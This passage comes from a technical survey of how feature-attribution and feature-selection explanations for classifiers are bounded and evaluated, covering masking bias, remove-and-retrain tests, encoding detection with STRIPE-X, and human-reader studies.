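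Suppose the classes are equally common and both error rates are 5%. If κ and α are both 1, precision is at least 0.90, and the selected values carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the class on average. With κ = 6, these lower bounds fall to 0.71 and 0.13 bits. With κ = 20, the bound on precision falls below 0.5, and no information is guaranteed.

The number κ measures what Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. In their example, where κ is 6, one class has six pictures with a different fruit in each and one picture with six fish. The other class has six pictures with one of those fish in each and one picture with all six fruits. The honest selector shows fruit for the first class and fish for the second. This fails only for the two pictures with six objects, and the adversary can exploit only those two, so both error rates are 1/7. But each fruit or fish appears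 once in each class, so it carries no information about the class on its own. The second predictor that Yu and colleagues use to detect codes in text would fail on the same example.

The other number, α, compares how often the two selectors succeed on inputs where a persuasive selection exists. If the adversary is much weaker than the honest selector, ε_s can be low even though the classifier relies on a code. An exhaustive search avoids this problem for small tables, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven features from 14. For larger inputs, an auditor would need an adversary about as powerful as the company's own selector.

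The guarantee also requires exactly two classes and one correct class for every input. Its main weakness is that nobody can currently check whether κ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even when κ is large, the features that exploit it would be hard for the honest selector to find. Unlike conditional replacement, their approach does not require a model of the data distribution.

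In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, and penalised the honest selector for showing the person's sex. Without an adversary, the selector showed education for men and working hours for women, and the classifier still discriminated. With an adversary, the selector showed sex again. A larger penalty made it stop showing sex, but accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex, and the selector could use them as proxies when they were present.

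They also tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, where they could estimate precision by finding other images that matched on the selected pixels. The measured precision was always above the bound. The bound was tight for large selections but loose for small ones, partly because the classifier tended to identify only one of the two digits.

### The information in each query

Methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP hide random sets of features, run the model and use its outputs to estimate which features matter. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats this as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the set of relevant features, and each run of the model carries a limited amount of information about it.

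If k of d features are relevant and every such set is equally likely, identifying the set takes

log₂ C(d, k) bits

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 features from 100, so identifying the right ones takes about 26.2 bits. A model that answers only yes or no provides at most one bit per query, so no method can reliably identify them in fewer than 27 queries. With 13 queries, a standard result known as Fano's inequality implies that any method names the wrong set at least 46% of the time.

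A model that returns a numerical score can provide more than one bit. Karakaya and Ercetin mainly consider scores that are a weighted sum of the visible features plus normally distributed noise. A query then provides at most

½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits. If the signal variance is three times the noise variance, this is one bit per query. If it is a tenth of the noise variance, a query provides only 0.07 bits, and identifying 5 features out of 100 takes at least 381 queries. The strong converse, a theorem from communication theory, adds that if the required bits per query stay above this limit as problems grow, the probability of error approaches 1. Below the limit, an exhaustive search over all sets succeeds with a probability that approaches 1.

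In a simulation with 2 relevant features out of 12, the exhaustive search began to succeed at about the predicted number of queries. Lasso regression, used here to represent LIME, needed more queries, and ordinary regression, used to represent KernelSHAP, needed the most. Between the predicted number and the number each regression needs, the queries contain enough information to identify the relevant features, but the regression fails to do so.

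Another experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial model that added up the brightness of the face, plus some noise. With 300 queries, the estimated importance map matched the true one well when the image had far fewer than 150 regions, but much less well as the number of regions approached 300. Karakaya and Ercetin interpret this as the information limit. However, they used a regression with one unknown per region, which becomes unreliable when there are as many unknowns as queries, even if the queries contain enough information to recover the map.

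The bound is hard to apply to real models because most have no random noise. Karakaya and Ercetin treat any departure from a weighted sum as noise, and say this gives a lower bound on the information per query. An impossibility claim needs an upper bound, since a method that accounted for the model's nonlinear behaviour might get more information from each query. The limit for yes-or-no answers doesn't depend on the noise assumption. Neither version sets a minimum number of queries for L2X to explain a new prediction, because its selector has already been trained on the model's outputs for many other inputs.

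### What scores can't determine

Additional queries make scores more accurate, but even exact scores may not answer a user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some scoring methods can do no better than random guessing when someone uses the scores to infer how a model behaves. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the difference between the output and a reference output.
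- The method is linear, so the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, which is easily true of neural networks.

For example, a person with x = 1 gets a score of +2 under both the earlier model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and the model g(x) = 2x. A slight increase in x lowers the output of f but raises the output of g, so the score can't show which way the output will move. With a single input, completeness alone forces the two scores to be equal. In larger models, linearity means that adding a function whose scores are all zero leaves every score unchanged, even if it changes the model's behaviour near the input.

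Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding features it wrongly relies on, and advising people how to change a decision. They name SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods covered. The Shapley version of quantitative input influence also meets the conditions when it explains a single output probability, with either marginal or conditional replacement. It doesn't when the quantity of interest is an absolute gap between groups, because the absolute value isn't linear. The Banzhaf index and SAGE don't meet the conditions either, because the Banzhaf index is not complete and SAGE divides a loss that isn't linear in the model.

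The theorem doesn't cover L2X, INVASE, REAL-X or sufficient sets, since these return subsets rather than complete and linear scores. This isn't evidence that they would do better on the same tasks. For f and g, all of them could return the set {x}, which doesn't show the direction of x's effect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because once the task is defined, running the model repeatedly can outperform many complex scoring methods. If a refused applicant wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision, the lender can rerun the model with a higher income.

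## How selected inputs are tested

Rerunning a model with a higher income can show whether the change would alter its decision. There is no equally direct way to check that ten particular words decided how a model classified a review, because nobody knows in advance which words a trained network relies on. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and a good score means something different in each. They run the model on the selected inputs alone, retrain it with inputs removed, create tasks whose relevant features they already know, or ask people to guess the model's output from the selected inputs.

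### Running the original model on masked inputs

Chen and colleagues test selections automatically with a measure they call post-hoc accuracy. They blank out everything outside the selection, run the original model on the rest and count how often it returns its original label. When L2X selected the inputs from film reviews, the model returned its original label about nine times in ten. The test uses the model's output on the blanked-out review as an estimate of P(Y | x_S), the fixed-subset conditional.

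Jethani and colleagues object that such inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, so there is no reason to expect any particular output. The film-review classifier's training data included blanks, because Chen and colleagues padded short reviews to 400 positions, but it did not include reviews with ten words scattered among 390 blanks. The digit images have a further problem because hidden patches look like background. An 8 with its left edge hidden looks like a 3, so hiding a patch can add evidence for one of the two labels.

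A good score shows that the original model keeps its label when the rest of the input is filled in one particular way. That is much weaker than sufficiency, which covers many ways of filling it in. A good score also doesn't show that the selected words produced the original label. The AIM results showed that nearly every film review contains ten words that yield a positive label and ten that yield a negative one.

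### Missingness bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example from brain scans. A classifier correctly found a tumour in a complete scan, but its answer changed to "healthy" when they blanked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, the errors leaned towards "healthy". The usual measure of this missingness bias is the divergence

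D(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on complete inputs)

Suppose a classifier reports a tumour in 75% of complete scans but in only 25% of masked ones. The bias is then 0.79 bits.

Earlier remedies fill the gaps with realistic content, retrain the model on masked inputs or change its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its output. If z is the list of scores that the model gives to the classes, their method, MCal, replaces it with

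Wz + b

The method fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected output for a randomly masked input matches the model's label for the complete input. For example, if masking raised the score for "healthy" by the same amount in every scan, subtracting that amount would correct the scores. The fitting problem is convex, so ordinary training reaches the best correction of this form.

On eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or a new architecture did. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial distortion of the output. MCal succeeds partly because it fits a separate correction for each share of hidden features. A single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining.

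The measure is lenient because it compares only frequencies. A classifier that guessed at random on masked scans would show no missingness bias by this measure if its guesses had the right proportions. The evidence that MCal improves explanations is also partly circular. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence after the correction. But MCal is trained to keep the model's original label on masked inputs, so we would expect the model to keep more of its confidence whichever features remain. With MCal, the explanation describes the model together with its correction. MCal also needs the scores for every class, which some commercial models don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes.

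### Retraining without the top pixels

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test that avoids unfamiliar inputs altogether. It is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the method under test to score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average colour.
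3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The faster the accuracy falls as more pixels go, the better the method's score.

Retraining on the altered images makes a large difference. ResNet-50 labelled 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unlike those the network was trained on, not from lost information.

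Plain gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels under ROAR. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better. The comparison required training 1,350 networks, five for each combination of 18 methods, five levels of removal and three datasets. *IROF* (2020), which proposes a test that needs less computation, estimates that running ROAR on the methods it compares would take 241 days on eight graphics processors.

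Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the explanation. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. Their own check on artificial data shows how the two can differ. They generated 16 features from

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where the label is 1 if z is positive, η is a disturbance that all the features share, and ε is separate noise for each feature. The vector a is zero except in its first four places, so only four features contain z. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the other twelve on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. Under ROAR, it stayed level until all twelve were gone.

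They count this as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the aim is to explain the data. But the original model, a least-squares fit, uses the twelve features to help subtract the shared disturbance, which is roughly ten times as large as the signal. Removing them damages that model, even though a new one doesn't need them.

Redundancy causes a related problem, because if three lifting tests always give the same result, accuracy doesn't fall until ROAR has removed all three. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove several different fractions of the pixels and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

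### What the gaps reveal

A retrained network can use the positions of the removed pixels as well as the values of the remaining ones, so the mask can reveal the label here too. Suppose a method marks exactly the inked pixels of a handwritten 3. Replacing them with grey leaves a grey 3 on a black background, which the retrained network can easily classify, so the method gets a poor score even though it found all the ink.

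If the new network trains on the selected pixels instead of the remaining ones, the same leak raises the score. L2X's predictor used this leak when it recognised digits from one pixel. Jethani and colleagues warn that a retrained network can learn whatever code a selector has put into its masks, so retraining isn't an independent check for encoding.

In 2022, Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD, a variant of ROAR that changes how pixels are removed to reduce such confusions. They argued that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on the mutual information between the altered image and the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) uses this argument against both tests. A map scores well when this mutual information is low, but that doesn't show that the map contains information about the model.

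One counterexample to ROAR has two fair coins, and the label equals the first. A map marks whichever coin the model supposedly uses as important, and ROAR removes that coin. If each coin is equally likely to be marked, the altered data carry 0.34 bits about the label on average. If the map instead always marks the first coin, the altered data carry 0 bits, which is a perfect score, even though the map no longer depends on the model.

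Song and colleagues found the same effect in photographs of birds. They compared two ways of removing pixels, neither of which depends on the image or the model. One removes scattered pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same area. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
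| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The random rectangle is a far better explanation than the random pixels by ROAR's standard. Blurring a map also makes its mask more compact, and it can't add information about the model. In 81 comparisons across three datasets, blurring with a Gaussian filter still improved the ROAR score 76 times and the ROAD score 78 times. Many of the improvements were small, and the comparisons share data and methods, so they aren't 81 independent results. Even so, the pattern makes beating a random mask weak evidence for a method when the random mask consists of scattered pixels and the method's masks form blobs. A fairer baseline would be a random mask with the same shape as the method's mask.

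### Encoding as a conditional dependence

Detecting encoding requires a definition that doesn't depend on any particular trick. Puli and colleagues define it through the event that a selector chooses a given set S. Let E_S be 1 when the selector chooses S and 0 otherwise. The selector encodes if it produces, with a probability above zero, selections for which Y and E_S are dependent given the values x_S. This requires two things:

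- The values in S don't settle whether the selector chooses S, so P(E_S = 1 | x_S) is below 1.
- The choice adds information about the output, so P(y | x_S, E_S = 1) differs from P(y | x_S, E_S = 0).

The exclusive-or selector discussed earlier shows coin 1 when the output is 0 and coin 2 when it is 1. Suppose it shows coin 1, with the value 1. Among all cases in which coin 1 is 1, the selector shows it only half of the time, which meets the first condition. Among these same cases, the output is always 0 when coin 1 is shown and always 1 when it isn't, which meets the second, so the selector encodes. A selector that always shows coin 1 doesn't encode, because its choice never varies. One that tosses a third, irrelevant coin to decide which of the two to show doesn't encode either, because its choice depends on a hidden toss that is unrelated to the output.

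For selectors that look only at the features, this is the same as the label leakage that Oosterhuis and colleagues describe. Puli and colleagues also grade tests by how well they detect encoding. A test detects encoding weakly if only non-encoding selections can reach the best possible score, and strongly if every non-encoding selection scores higher than every encoding one.

### Which tests rank non-encoding selections first

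Puli and colleagues examine the tests on a noisy version of the control-flow example. The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are fair coin flips. The output copies x₁ if x₃ is 1 and x₂ if x₃ is 0, with a 10% chance of error. A selector shows whichever of x₁ and x₂ is copied and hides x₃. It encodes, because x₃ can be inferred from its choice.

ROAR gives this selector a perfect score because the inputs left after removal, x₃ and the coin that didn't matter, together carry no information about the output. Puli and colleagues prove the same for FRESH, a test for text, so neither test detects encoding even weakly. They describe FRESH as deleting the selected words instead of blanking them.

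EVAL-X weakly detects encoding. In its log-probability form, its score is the negative of the message length from Theorem 1, averaged over cases. Only a selection that predicts the output as well as all the inputs do can reach the best score, and such a selection can't be encoding. But a selection of only a few inputs often can't reach that score, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. In the example, the average message is 0.64 bits for the encoding selector, 0.88 bits for always showing x₁, and 1 bit for always showing x₃. Puli and colleagues prove that no selector limited to one feature scores better than the encoding one.

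Measuring accuracy instead of log-probability makes EVAL-X even weaker. Someone who sees x₁ = 1 would guess that the output is 1, and the encoding selector makes that guess right 90% of the time, as often as a guess based on all three coins. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* exploits this kind of weakness with film reviews. It selects words by how strongly they are associated with the label the model gave the full review, and uses nothing else about the model. With selections of 10 to 100 words, the EVAL-X versions of accuracy and AUROC were too close to the ordinary versions to flag the selections as encoded.

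STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · E[I(E_S; Y | X_S = x_S)]

The last factor is the average information that the choice of S gives about the output beyond what the values in S already give. It is zero exactly when there is no encoding. For the exclusive-or selector it is 1 bit, and the EVAL-X score is −1 bit. With α = 20, the value used in all the paper's experiments, the STRIPE-X score is −21 bits. Always showing coin 1 scores −1 bit, and showing both coins scores 0.

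Higher scores are better, and a non-encoding selection can never score below −H(Y), the score for showing nothing. Any selection that scores lower must therefore encode, if the estimates are right. Puli and colleagues tested this on images with four patches. The two left patches have the same colour, and each right patch shows a cat or a dog. The upper animal determines the label if the colour is blue, and the lower one does if it is red. For these images, −H(Y) is −0.69 in natural logarithms.

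| Selection | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that determines the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The single patch that best supports the full prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that determines the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

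Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding selections first. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it made the selection in the last row for every image. This agrees with the earlier finding that REAL-X's selector leaks, even though its predictor can't learn a code.

The guarantee lets α depend on the two selections being compared, so no fixed α catches every case. With α = 20, a selector that shortens the message by 0.5 bits gains more than it loses to the penalty if it leaks less than 0.025 bits. The factor of 20 also magnifies small estimation errors, which is why the first row of the table loses 0.04 to a penalty that should be zero. Errors in EVAL-X can be more serious. Puli and colleagues describe a faulty version that always predicts 1 from one noise feature and 0 from another, so a selector could get a perfect score by showing only noise.

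STRIPE-X may not rank selectors as a user would. The lender approves applicants who meet three conditions. Suppose one selector shows refused applicants the first condition they failed and shows approved applicants condition A. It leaks only when it shows that A was met, which happens for one applicant in eight, but it scores −2.28 bits. A selector that always shows an irrelevant field, such as the applicant's favourite colour, ranks higher, at −0.54 bits. A refused applicant would surely prefer the first selector. STRIPE-X is better suited to detecting when a selection hides something than to choosing between explanations.

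### Words selected by a language model

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X on explanations from the language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews from a template. Each review describes the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, then ends with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The ending is therefore a control-flow feature. Llama 3 had to state the sentiment about the film and name the words it based its answer on.

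For the five most common kinds of selection, the EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the estimated leak was 0.114, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the cutoff of −0.69. In more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending. In one review, it selected only "hollow", and when the ending reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". A reader would conclude from these explanations that the adjective alone determined the prediction.

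The prompt may be partly responsible for this result, because it called for as few words as possible and also for every word that Llama 3 had looked at, and these instructions conflict. The template also makes the missing ending much more important than it would be in most real reviews. Still, the result shows that an instruction to include everything isn't enough to prevent encoding.

### Tasks with known relevant features

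In a synthetic task, researchers generate the output themselves, so they know which features it depends on. They can also calculate the fixed-subset conditional exactly and measure encoding without training an evaluator. L2X and INVASE leave out feature 11 about half of the time on such a task, and researchers can be sure this is an error because they made the output depend on that feature.

Success is harder to interpret, because the known features belong to the formula that generated the data, while the explanation is supposed to describe a trained network. Chen and colleagues say their network's error rate lets them safely assume that it learned the important features and ignored the noise. That is plausible for ten independent features, but if the features were correlated, a network could reach the same error rate by using a feature correlated with an important one. The test would then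 count an accurate explanation of that network as a mistake. One way to avoid this problem is to build the dependence into the classifier itself, as Datta and colleagues did when they made theirs reject members of one group in certain ZIP codes.

Independent features also remove the main difficulty, because marginal and conditional replacement agree, no feature can serve as a proxy for another, and only one answer to which features matter is reasonable. Most inputs in the 2018 tasks were independent. Hide&Seek found nearly all the relevant features on synthetic tasks, but only two thirds on one task built from real credit-card records.

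The choice of measure can hide a failure even when the relevant features are known. Chen and colleagues reported the median rank of the relevant features in each case. Their switch task has five relevant features, so a perfect explanation ranks them 1 to 5, with a median of 3. An explanation that ranks four of them first and puts the control-flow feature last, in tenth place, also has a median of 3. Their test therefore couldn't have detected this omission, which Jethani and colleagues later found.

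### Guesses by human readers

In the test of L2X on 500 film reviews, online readers who saw only the ten selected words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time. A strength of using human readers is that they don't know any code the selector might use to signal the prediction through its choice of inputs. They couldn't identify a digit from a single black pixel, for example, so the worst kind of encoding would fail the test.

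Subtler encoding would pass this test. Someone who saw only "hollow" in one of the template reviews would guess a negative sentiment, as the model did, without learning that the ending mattered. Readers should also be able to guess the model's label from the words chosen in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, since those words are associated with the label, although the procedure for choosing them doesn't examine how the model reached it.

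The 84.4% agreement also doesn't show that the words reflect the classifier and not simply the review. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, so a selector that ignored it and picked words showing the writer's true opinion could reach about 90% agreement. The two possibilities would give different results only on the reviews that the classifier got wrong, about 50 out of 500, and Chen and colleagues don't report those separately.

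Leaving out the reviews whose words seemed neutral makes this worse. If a classifier relied on punctuation or an actor's name, an accurate explanation would look neutral, and the test would exclude that review. The exclusion can also change the agreement rate considerably. If a fifth of the reviews had been neutral, readers would have matched the classifier on only 67.5% of all 500.

For images, *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) compared how people and automatic tests rank explanation methods. ROAR's ranking was closer to people's than the ranking from a similar test without retraining, which correlated negatively with people's in some settings. This supports retraining only if people are good judges of what a network uses. They may simply prefer compact regions that cover the object, which also score well under ROAR.

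A more demanding test would measure what people can do with an explanation. One group would see the selected features and another would not, and both would predict the model's output on new or altered inputs, or identify which of its predictions are wrong. One of the user studies that Kumar and colleagues cite tested whether people could identify wrong predictions and found no evidence that SHAP helped.

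Even a perfect selection of inputs might not help much in explaining tasks that take several reasoning steps. Puli and colleagues imagine a model that correctly answers "Eileen Gu" when asked who won a ski event three years after her debut in 2021. A selector could return the name of the event and the phrase about the debut. Both are relevant, but a reader can't tell from them whether the model added three to 2021 and then looked up the winner for 2024.
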